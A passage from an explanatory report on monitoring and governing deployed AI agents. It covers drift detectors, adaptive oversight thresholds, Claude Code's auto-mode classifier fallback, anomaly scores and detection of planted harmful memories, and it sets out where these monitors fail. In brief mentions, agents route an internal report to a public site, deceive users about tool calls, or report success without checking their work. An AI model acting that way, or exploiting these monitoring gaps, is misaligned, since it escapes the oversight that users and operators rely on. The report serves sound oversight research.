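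The drawback is that tightening can trigger more tightening. The drift part of the index is the gap between measured drift and its threshold, divided by the threshold. With drift at 0.04 bits and a threshold of 0.085, it equals 0.53. If Autopilot tightens the threshold to 0.05, it drops to 0.20 even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The lower index can then trigger further tightening, until the thresholds reach their minimum and the system stops the agent. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that tightening lowers the index and accept this as a bias towards caution. At the refund company, though, a few unusual weeks could leave the agent heavily restricted long after conditions return to normal, unless someone intervenes.

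A separate learning process can also adjust the drift thresholds slowly, using the results of past decisions. It scores +1.5 for blocking a bad action, +0.5 for allowing a harmless one, −1 for allowing a bad one and −2 for blocking a harmless one. Blocking therefore scores 2.5 points more than allowing if the action is bad and 2.5 points less if it is harmless, so the learner does best when it blocks only actions that are more likely bad than harmless. That is a loose standard for a payment of several thousand dollars, although Marín and Chaudhary present the scores as cautious.

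RiskGate has no measured detection or false alarm rates. The evidence for it is a comparison with eleven failures that other researchers documented in live agents. Marín and Chaudhary themselves judge that it would cover two of these failures well, eight partly and one poorly.

### Authority that shrinks with uncertainty

Dixon's approach doesn't block actions. It blends the AI's recommendation with the recommendation of an established process:

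$$u^{\text{Exec}} = \alpha\,u^{\text{AI}} + (1 - \alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the AI's share of authority, from 0 to 1. If the refund agent suggests $60 in compensation, the company's standard rule gives $40, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the customer gets $45.

The main influence on $\alpha$ is a quantity that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

$$\text{BaR} = H\,(1 + D)\,C$$

To calculate it, the organisation lists the possible states of the world and keeps a probability for each. $H$ measures how unsure the organisation is, from 0 when it is certain to 1 when every state is equally likely. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latest probabilities and the previous ones, so $D$ rises when beliefs change abruptly. $C$ is the expected loss across those states.

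Suppose the refund company considers two states: its large supplier is sound and the average loss is $1 per case, or the supplier is failing and the average loss is $10. The policy uses the $\alpha$ that gives the best overall score, and Belief-at-Risk (BaR) lowers that score in proportion to the authority the AI receives. In a simplified version, the score gains $10\alpha$ points for following the agent, loses $\alpha$ points for each unit of BaR, and loses $4\alpha^2$ points for departing from the standard rule. The best choice is then $\alpha = (10 - \text{BaR})/8$, with a maximum of 1.

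| Day | Chance that the supplier is failing | $H$ | $D$ | $C$ | BaR | $\alpha$ | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 5% | 0.29 | 0 | $1.45 | 0.42 | 1 | $60 |
| Monday | 40% | 0.97 | 0.56 | $4.60 | 6.95 | 0.38 | about $48 |
| Tuesday | 99% | 0.08 | 0.86 | $9.91 | 1.49 | 1 | $60 |

On Monday the formula works as intended. The company is unsure and its beliefs have just changed, so the agent loses most of its authority. On Tuesday the company is almost certain that the supplier has failed, so the agent gets all its authority back, even though the expected loss has more than doubled and nobody has checked how the agent performs after a supplier failure. When the company is completely certain, $H$ is 0 and so is Belief-at-Risk, however large the loss. Dixon's full objective has a separate penalty for operational risk, omitted from the simplified version, that would have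 to prevent this problem.

Belief-at-Risk also depends on the list of known states, because it measures doubt about which of them the organisation is in. If something happens that isn't on the list, the calculation still divides all the probability among the listed states, and may put nearly all of it on a wrong one.

Dixon proves that a higher Belief-at-Risk never leads to more authority for the AI, as long as the other parts of the objective don't push the other way. In the simulations, an AI recommended investments and the policy decided how far to follow it. The averages below come from 500 runs of each setting:

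| Setting | Annual growth, AI alone | Annual growth, established process alone | Annual growth, Dixon's blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently bad AI | −0.4% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| AI that becomes unreliable | −2.5% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Improving AI | 7.5% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| "Perfect" AI | 8.9% | 4.7% | 6.1% |

The blend protected well against an AI that became unreliable. With the "perfect" AI, it gave up about two-thirds of the extra growth that full delegation would have produced. In a replay of historical market data, Dixon deliberately degraded stored AI outputs. The AI's average share of authority was 0.174 with unreliable outputs and 0.539 with reliable ones.

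Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones. It scored highest in three of four settings on a measure of good governance, but the policy was built to maximise what that measure scores. On risk-adjusted investment returns, it tied in average rank with a simple rule based on the AI's reported confidence.

The method suits investment decisions because a fund can buy 38% of what the AI suggests, but it doesn't suit all-or-nothing actions such as deleting a customer's record. It also needs an established process that still works after the change. If the refund company switches to store credit on Wednesday and nobody updates the standard rule, reducing the agent's authority means relying more on an outdated rule.

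### What is already running

Programmers using Claude Code already have an automatic fallback to manual approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it and is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

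This moves oversight from level 2 of the five-level scale, automated checks, to human approval at level 3 or 4. According to *auto mode*, an unofficial guide from Claude Almanac, auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the waiting action. This release rule is much less demanding than the refund company's, which requires 300 reviews.

The two counts detect different problems. Three blocks in a row suggest the agent keeps pursuing a goal the classifier doesn't allow. The total of twenty also depends on the session's length. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, a session of about 2,000 harmless actions will reach twenty blocks.

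Manual approval may not be the stricter check, either. In Anthropic's trial, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found severe harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the trial because users who choose manual approval may do different work. Still, falling back to manual approval brings in someone who knows what the task was meant to achieve, which could help when the agent and the classifier keep disagreeing.

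Anthropic has tested the classifier much more than the fallback. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. These results don't show whether three and twenty are good thresholds.

Published architectures for agents combine similar limits. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes one for agents that manage software on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers. How much an agent may do alone depends on the environment and the risk of the action. For example, an agent might change a test system freely but need approval to change the live one. Rate limits, spending caps and circuit breakers then restrain an agent that goes wrong while acting within its permissions, such as one that keeps restarting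 the same service. A software circuit breaker typically cuts off a connection after repeated failures.

Podala Narasimha assumes an attacker may already control the agent, and so places the limits outside the language model. In one example, Kubernetes rejects any request from an agent to delete a running service, even if the agent uses stolen credentials to get around the usual checkpoint. The architecture relies largely on existing tools, but Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the combination stops attacks.

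Counts of blocks, failures and spending can indirectly reveal that the environment has changed. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt. It didn't have to detect that the drive had stopped working, because publishing the report publicly was recognisably dangerous.

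The refund company's new account tool would be harder to catch this way. Each edit succeeds, costs the same as before and looks like thousands of earlier edits, so none of the counts rises while the tool deletes customers' data. A trigger could catch this early only if it tracked the edits and their effects, such as the number of account entries that disappear each hour.

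## Can drift detectors tell that the world has changed?

A drift detector can detect that a stream of numbers has changed, but it can't always show whether the change makes the agent's actions wrong. The stream might be the number of requests about missing deliveries each hour, or the number of mistakes reviewers find each day. Any single reading is noisy, so the detector needs a rule for deciding when a run of unusual readings is too long to be chance.

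### Adding up small deviations

One of the oldest such rules is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest reading, measured in standard deviations (the typical size of ordinary variation) above the average of the reference period. The detector subtracts an allowance $k$ from every reading so that ordinary noise doesn't build up. The sum starts at 0, never falls below it, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$. Designers usually set $k$ to half the size of the shift they most want to detect. A two-sided chart runs a second sum to detect falls.

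The textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ in which the true average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading.

| Reading | $x_t$ | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

A simpler rule that flags any single reading more than three standard deviations from the average would have missed this shift. No reading went that high, and the highest, 2.14, came before the shift.

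SAS, a statistics software company, publishes tables of how many readings a CUSUM chart takes on average to raise an alarm. The table below gives these averages for three two-sided charts with $k = 0.5$, along with the textbook chapter's figures for the simpler rule.

| Rule | No shift (false alarm) | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, $h = 4$ | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
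| CUSUM, $h = 5$ | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM, $h = 6$ | 1,277 | 51 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Single reading beyond 3 standard deviations | 370 | 155 | 43.9 | 2.0 |

There is a trade-off between quick detection, few false alarms and sensitivity to small changes. Raising $h$ from 5 to 6 makes false alarms almost three times rarer, but a shift of half a standard deviation then takes 13 more readings to detect. Setting $k = 0.25$ and $h = 10$ tunes the chart to small shifts. It then detects a shift of half a standard deviation in 37 readings and gives a false alarm only once every 1,036 readings, but takes 14 readings instead of 10 to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

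The delays are counted in readings, so how long they last depends on how often the company takes a reading. With $h = 5$ and hourly readings, the refund company would get a false alarm about every 19 days and detect a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 hours. With daily readings, false alarms would come about 15 months apart, but the same shift would take about 10 days to detect. Running more charts also adds false alarms. If the company ran 20 independent hourly charts, it would get about one false alarm a day in total.

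These figures are based on the assumption that the readings are independent and normally distributed. Customer requests often arrive in clusters, as when a delayed lorry leads to an afternoon of complaints, so a real chart would probably give more false alarms than the table shows.

### Inputs or errors?

A detector can test either the agent's inputs, such as customers' messages, or the agent's errors. Testing inputs takes little extra work because the messages arrive anyway, but it can miss concept drift, in which the correct response to the same input changes.

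Thursday at the refund company could go two ways. In one version, customers of the failed supplier are still entitled to cash. In the other, the company switched them to store credit on Wednesday, but neither the customers nor the agent has heard about the new rule. The same 10,000 messages therefore arrive in both versions, and the agent gives the same answers. A program that reads the messages, with or without the answers, receives identical data, so it must raise an alarm in both versions or in neither. Its chance of detecting the new rule is exactly its false alarm rate. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the data contain no trace of the change. Complaints might eventually provide one, but few customers complain about getting cash when they were due credit.

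Testing for changes in the error rate solves this problem if someone supplies the right answers (labels). It also avoids many pointless alarms. If thousands of customers write in about wet parcels and the agent handles them well, the inputs change a great deal but the error rate stays the same. The drawback is that labels take work to produce, and at the refund company they come from the same 200 daily reviews that everything else depends on.

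### Stretching a few labels further

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* makes a small number of human labels go further by adding guesses from a second model. At each step, the method estimates the error rate as

$$\hat{R}_t = \eta\,u_t + (e_t - \eta\,g_t)$$

The second model guesses the answers to cases no person has labelled, and $u_t$ is the monitored model's error rate on those cases, measured against the guesses. On the cases people have labelled, $e_t$ is the monitored model's true error rate and $g_t$ is its error rate measured against the second model's guesses. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the guesses.

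Suppose $\eta = 1$ and the second model's guesses give an error rate of 20% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases they give 18%, but people find 25%. The guesses are 7 points too low there, so the correction adds 7 points to the 20%, giving an estimate of 27%. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. The process then takes longer, though, because the guesses do little to reduce the noise, and the software lowers $\eta$ in response.

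The monitor averages these estimates over all steps so far and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds the normal error rate, plus its own margin, by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true average error rate stays within that tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever gives a false alarm stays below a limit set by the user. This is a stronger guarantee than CUSUM's, since a CUSUM chart eventually gives a false alarm however well the agent works. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift and any quality of second model, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the stream, so the refund company couldn't use reviews of actions that another alarm had flagged.

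The language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model answering questions from several standard tests. Each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, the researchers introduced harder questions, chosen because a larger model had failed them. The true average error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the labels. With a better second model, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. In a separate test without a harmful shift, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout.

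The gain over labels alone is modest, and the delay is long. Between the shift and the alarm at step 500, the monitor used 300 human labels. The refund company's staff would need a day and a half to produce that many, and the agent would take another 15,000 actions in that time. The harder questions caused a large rise in errors, and a smaller rise would take longer to confirm.

The average itself causes a bigger problem for an agent with a long good record. Suppose the refund agent has had a 1% error rate for 365 days, the rate then jumps to 6%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. Even if staff review every action, the average since monitoring began doesn't pass 2% for another 91 days. The company could restart the monitor every week to keep earlier results out of the average, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If that chance is limited to 5% per week, the guarantee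 allows two or three false alarms a year.

### Can a detector recognise harm without labels?

Several recent methods try to ignore harmless shifts without asking people for any new labels. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, present one called CALD for models that make predictions from tables of data. These models read a table of past cases with known answers and predict the answers for new cases, without further training. CALD tests a new batch of cases in four steps:

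1. It records the model's predictions for the batch.
2. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict those predictions while still giving the right answers on a small set of familiar, labelled cases.
3. It measures the retrained model's loss on the familiar cases, a score that is lower when the model gives more weight to the right answers.
4. It raises an alarm if the loss is unusually low compared with earlier trials on familiar batches.

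A low loss is a bad sign because it means the model could be made to reverse its predictions on the batch without doing worse on familiar cases. If the batch resembles past cases, the model's predictions are confident, and reversing them interferes with what it has learned. Its predictions are uncertain and change easily when the batch is unfamiliar in a way that matters.

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, using two models and four severities of shift. CALD matched or beat the others at detecting harmful shifts and had the best overall balance on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the damage a shift did, not with its size. If the settings are fixed in advance, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen rate and $K$ is the number of trials on familiar batches. For example, a chosen rate of 5% and 99 trials give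 a limit of 6%.

The theory behind detection is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss falls under extreme shifts, but their proof relies on a condition that failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. They did find the proposed mechanism on nine of the ten when they measured it directly. The false alarm guarantee doesn't cover their main comparison, because they tuned one setting there using data they knew to be shifted.

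*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) also uses a model's disagreement with itself and proves, under certain assumptions, that its method detects harmful shifts from a limited number of cases. But in an image experiment in the prediction-powered paper, the error rate passed the tolerance at step 600 and a monitor without labels never raised an alarm. The prediction-powered monitor responded at about step 760.

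The argument about the two Thursdays applies to every label-free method. If a new rule leaves the inputs and the model unchanged, CALD gives the same result before and after the rule takes effect. CALD also requires retraining part of the model, which a company can't do if it can access its agent's language model only through a supplier's service. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states that recent methods for separating harmful from harmless shift raise an alarm but don't connect it to any operational response.

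### What can a detector track in an agent?

An agent produces many more data streams to monitor than a model that answers single questions. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests giving each completed interaction a score, such as whether a person corrected the answer, and running a change detector on the scores. Drift can also start in the documents the agent retrieves or in the policy on what it should refuse. The refund company could track request types, the number of calls to each tool, failed calls, staff corrections, and refund sizes.

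Memory is another candidate, because agents often store notes and reuse them later. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) describes how an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder can turn into "clean up irrelevant files" as a coding agent summarises its notes. Every later step may then follow the notes correctly and still break the original instruction.

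In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find stored memories that lead an agent astray. They replayed tasks with one memory neutralised at a time to see which memories changed the agent's behaviour, then trained the detector to predict this without replays. Across three sets of tests and three agents, its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it found 48% to 73% of the harmful memories.

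In one of the harder tests, only about 4% of memories were harmful and the detector found 55% of them. Among 1,000 memories, it would correctly flag about 23 and wrongly flag about 96. The tests used memories that an attacker had planted, so they don't show how well the detector would find an honest note that has gone out of date, such as "customers of this supplier get cash".

Persona drift is a gradual loss of the behaviour a user asked for, as when a coding agent stops checking its work before reporting success. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector, made by Wang's employer, that compares each of the user's prompts with short descriptions of good and bad working habits. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.83 on real coding sessions labelled by a language model, and 0.92 on 100 artificial prompts. Wang used the artificial prompts to set the alarm thresholds, so 0.83 is the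 better guide. Rewriting the descriptions from general maxims into concrete sentences about a task raised the AUROC on the artificial prompts from 0.51, which is no better than guessing, to 0.79. The detector scores only what the user writes, so it can miss an agent that misbehaves after an ordinary request.

Other work on agent drift hasn't yet tested alarms. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, measure how much each message in a conversation shapes the next one. They could establish this for the language model's side in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model, and they report no false alarm rate or detection delay. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42% fall in task success over long interactions, but the figure comes from a simulation.

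### What counts as normal?

Every detector described so far compares the present with a reference period, and that period is hard to choose for agents. Language models' outputs vary even when nothing around them has changed. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated runs at a common randomness setting sometimes gave a different output every time. A company therefore has to measure this ordinary variation before it can call anything drift.

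Agents can also do the same job correctly in several ways. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) defines drift as the point after which an agent's trajectory no longer matches any valid way of completing the task. The definition is sensible, but nobody can list every valid way to handle a refund, for example. The paper's system decides how to recover from drift and relies on an outside detector to estimate where the drift began.

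Errors in measuring the reference period can make false alarms much more frequent. The textbook chapter shows that estimates of the standard deviation from a typical trial period are too low about half the time. By a standard approximation, an estimate that is 10% too low would shorten the average gap between false alarms on the chart with $h = 5$ from 465 readings to about 195.

A longer reference period would help if the agent stayed the same, but the supplier may replace its language model, and the company may give it new tasks. If the supplier replaced the model every 13 weeks, a company with an eight-week reference period would lack a complete one for eight of every 13 weeks. The company can partly avoid this by running stored requests through the new model before switching. It can also keep separate charts for customers' requests, which don't depend on the model. After a change, engineers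 can start the CUSUM at $h/2$ instead of 0. With $h = 5$, this cuts the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested whether a reference period should stay fixed or move forward. Five simulated agents answered 50 questions, and the right answers to ten of them kept changing. The agents could learn the new answers only by asking each other. A program tracked how the group's answers changed.

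The chart gave repeated alarms when the reference period was fixed, because the agents were learning, but their behaviour stayed mostly within the limits when the reference period moved to cover the latest 200 steps. A moving reference period also comes to treat harmful changes as normal if they are slow enough, which an attacker could exploit. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this tradeoff. At the refund company, an eight-week moving period would treat the flood of missing-delivery requests as normal after two months, whether or not anyone had checked how the agent handled them.

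More fundamentally, the same simulation shows that behaviour can be stable but wrong. Some agents kept the first answer they learned to each question. Their behaviour settled into a fixed pattern that a chart would not flag, while their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance. The agents that kept updating their answers were much more accurate, but their behaviour kept varying. When the world changes, an agent whose behaviour stays the same may therefore need more oversight than one whose behaviour varies.

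Xie argues that when a detector signals a lasting change, the company may need to suspend guarantees based on earlier data and rebuild them under the new conditions. An agent's good record is such a guarantee, so by the same reasoning an alarm should reset the count of successes that allowed oversight to loosen.

### One bad week, with detectors

The refund company had a supplier failure on Monday, a new refund rule on Wednesday and a faulty account tool on Friday. Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 1%, so 200 random reviews usually contain about two errors, with a standard deviation of 1.4. After Wednesday, the agent wrongly pays cash to 500 customers a day, and from Friday, the new tool damages 100 accounts a day. Each CUSUM chart uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. The prediction-powered monitor has a tolerance of one percentage point and has been running for a year.

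| Detector | Monday's supplier failure | Wednesday's refund rule | Friday's account tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on hourly requests about missing deliveries | Two to three hours, if requests rise by three standard deviations | No detection | No detection |
| CUSUM on errors in 200 random reviews a day | Only if the agent handles the new requests badly | Thursday, when staff review Wednesday's work | About six days of reviews |
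| Prediction-powered monitor | Only if the agent handles the new requests badly | About three months | No detection, because errors rise by only one point |
| Label-free test for harmful shift | Possible, but untested on agents like this one | No detection | No detection |
| CUSUM on account entries deleted each hour | No detection | No detection | About four hours |

In Wednesday's work, reviewers would find about 12 errors instead of two, which is enough to trigger an alarm immediately. But this works only if the reviewers know the new rule. If they still think customers should get cash, they will mark every wrong refund as correct.

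Friday's tool adds about two errors to each day's sample, a shift of 1.4 standard deviations. By the time the error chart raises an alarm, the tool has damaged about 600 accounts. Reviewers also have to open the accounts to find the damage. The deletion counter is much faster because it tracks exactly what went wrong. If about four entries normally disappear each hour, with a standard deviation of two, the tool doubles that number and the counter raises an alarm after about 17 accounts are damaged. But the company would have had to think to count deletions before the tool arrived.

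The company doesn't need statistics to detect two of the three changes, though, because its own staff changed the refund rule and installed the account tool. A trigger tied to its change log could tighten oversight before the agent handled its first case under the new conditions. Drift detectors are more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a supplier's failure or a silent update to the language model.

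## Can anomaly scores find the actions that need review?

An anomaly score can help reviewers find bad actions much faster than random sampling. It works less well just after the world changes, because many harmless actions then look unusual too. When the refund company's deletion counter raises an alarm, staff know something is wrong but not which of the day's 10,000 actions to review. Anomaly scores rank the actions, so staff can start with the highest-scoring ones.

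### Two ways to compute a score

Many anomaly scores come from a model that already does another job, such as sorting customers' messages into refunds, exchanges and complaints. Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a list of numbers. The numbers in the last list before the answer are called the input's features, and similar inputs tend to have similar features.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the average of past inputs, allowing for how the features normally vary together:

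$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu$ is the average list in the reference period, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which ones rise and fall together. If the past inputs belong to several classes, the usual method is to measure the distance to each class's average and keep the smallest.

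Suppose there are only two features, the refund amount and the order price, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and that they normally rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A large refund on an expensive order, two standard deviations above average on both, has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A refund of the same size on a cheap order, two standard deviations below the average price, has a distance of 8.9. Both requests are equally far from the average in ordinary straight-line distance, but the second has a larger Mahalanobis distance because large refunds on cheap orders almost never happen.

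*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this formula to a safety filter for software built on language models. It averages the numbers that the second-to-last layer produces for each piece of an input's text, measures how far that average is from past safe inputs and from past unsafe ones, and flags the input if it is far from both.

Maximum softmax probability uses the model's answer instead of its features. A classifier gives each label $k$ a raw score $z_k$, and the softmax formula turns the raw scores into probabilities:

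$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The highest of these probabilities serves as a measure of confidence, and a low value counts as anomalous. If a message gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for refund, exchange and complaint, the highest probability is 0.94. If the scores are instead 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the highest probability is 0.40, and a company that flags everything below 0.5 would send the message to a reviewer.

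### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that anomaly scores such as feature distance and softmax probability don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature distance measures how unusual the model's representation of the input is, and softmax probability measures how uncertain the model is about which of its known labels fits. Both can miss an out-of-distribution input because the model may not have learned the features that distinguish it, if its own task didn't require them.

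In one experiment, an image classifier that could tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy was shown dogs. A model can separate cats from trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing. Confidence failed in a similar test, where a network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence. Similarly, a model that sorts messages by topic may have no feature for the supplier, so a question about a failed supplier's order could look like any other refund request.

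Li and colleagues tested how much a better formula could help by building what they call an oracle. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a simple extra classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector is never trained on the unfamiliar images, so the oracle's result approximates the best any method could do with those features. Even the oracle made mistakes on difficult images, which means the features lacked the necessary information.

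Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When the researchers kept only the combinations of features that best exposed one set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best selection for one set made detection worse on others, so someone would have to know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like before choosing the features to detect them.

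Softmax probability was low for some familiar images and high for some unfamiliar ones. Photographs that show several objects are familiar, but the models labeled them with low confidence, so confidence barely separated them from unfamiliar images (an AUROC of about 0.6). Striped patterns weren't among the training labels, yet the models labeled them with as much confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images missed 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average.

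Detection improves slowly as models get larger. On the hardest of the three sets, a small model missed 83% of unfamiliar images at that threshold, and a far larger one pre-trained on internet-scale data missed 56%. The large model's oracle still had an error above 5%, and the best practical method did worse.

Another common remedy is to train an ensemble of several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that this disagreement fades as the training data grows, because the data determine what each model should learn, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They demonstrated the effect with a related technique, which estimates a range of plausible settings for a single model's last layer. The technique got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as they added familiar training data. By this argument, a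 longer record of normal work could weaken the signal.

Another approach is to add an "anything else" label. One model learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to flag hamsters and mice. Training a model to be unsure about a broad set of outliers improved most detection results, but it lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. An agent trained this way might raise more alarms when the world changes but also handle the change less well.

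Recent theory is more hopeful than earlier results, which suggested that a detector trained only on familiar examples often can't work even under strict assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detection may be impossible even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because any finite sample fits too many possible boundaries between them. If a gap of at least some fixed size separates the two groups, however, a detector can become as accurate as anyone wants, given enough examples. No fixed number of examples is enough in every case unless the familiar inputs also fit within a region of limited size, so the refund company could satisfy the gap condition and still not know whether eight weeks of messages are enough. The gap can also vanish inside a model even when people see an obvious difference,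 as the dogs and cats show.

### What happens with text?

Nearly all of these experiments use image classifiers. Li and colleagues ran one test on language, using BART, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They set thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar sentence pairs. Four confidence-based scores then flagged 4 to 5% of pairs taken from image captions, which is no better than guessing, and about 12 to 17% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. Missing the caption pairs may do little harm, since they pose the same task and the model may judge many of them correctly. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes detection for natural language as underexplored and notes that methods designed for images don't transfer easily to text, where each word depends on the ones before it.

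The length of a text can make a score look much better than it is. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested several scores computed from a small language model's internal representation of each message. One score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when only messages of similar length were compared. Matching by length also changes which messages are in the test, but the drop suggests that the score mostly measured length. At the refund company, such a score might flag a business customer for writing a long message about a 300-item order.

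Saghir also found scores that ranked messages backwards. With harmless messages as the reference, hateful ones tended to be closer to the average than other harmless ones, giving an AUROC of 0.444. The features did contain useful information, because a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds reached 0.644 with the same features. The explanation lies in how distances add up. For any group of messages,

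$$\text{average squared distance} = (\text{distance of the group's centre})^2 + \text{spread around that centre}$$

Suppose the harmless messages are centred on the reference average with a variance of 4, so their average squared distance from it is 4. The hateful messages are centred 1 unit away with a variance of 1, so their average squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Although the hateful messages are off-centre as a group, most of them individually look more normal than the harmless messages. Reviewers who started with the highest scores could easily find fewer hateful messages than by picking at random.

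The same reversal appeared for a second set of toxic comments and for ironic tweets. It didn't appear for spam or for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, and ten further comparisons showed no other clear case. A company can find out whether the reversal affects its score by checking how the score ranks cases that its staff have labelled.

False alarms on harmless but unfamiliar inputs are a more direct problem for automatic tightening. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless inputs in Swahili, a language missing from its reference data. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili examples, the false alarm rate fell to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught a similar share of misaligned behaviour overall.

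This quick repair would help the refund company on Monday, when its supplier fails. Staff could read 20 messages about the failed supplier, confirm that the agent handles them well, and add them to the reference data. But when the refund rule changes on Wednesday, the agent would start getting these messages wrong, and the monitor would still treat them as normal.

In the same benchmark, adding anomaly scores to guard models, which are trained to recognise harmful content, improved the detection of misbehaviour that nobody had planned for. But even the best combinations found very few cases in some tests, including ones where a model deceived users about its function calls or wrote insecure code.

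A single score also can't distinguish one kind of novelty from another. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, under a mild condition, very different changes in the inputs can produce exactly the same pattern of scores. In their image experiments, standard detectors separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones well, but the scores for corrupted images and for entirely new objects overlapped heavily. They propose recording many measurements for each input instead of one. At the refund company, a complaint about storm damage and an attempted fraud might both score 8.9, although the first calls for an ordinary refund and the second probably calls for freezing the account.

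### Scoring a whole trajectory

An agent can also go wrong through steps that each look normal. A refund agent might look up an order and issue the refund, then do both again for the same order. Trajectory detectors try to catch such mistakes by scoring the whole sequence of steps.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to read a trajectory and report whether it contains an anomaly and where the anomaly begins. They had few examples of agents going wrong, so they made their own:

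1. They took a successful trajectory and chose a step, usually in the middle.
2. They inserted a fault at that step. It could be bad reasoning or a wrong tool call, a pointless loop or detour, or a situation in which the agent should have stopped but carried on.
3. A language model then wrote the rest of the trajectory as if the fault had really happened.

The finished collection has 63,484 trajectories. Each anomaly comes with its undamaged original, so exactly half the data are anomalous.

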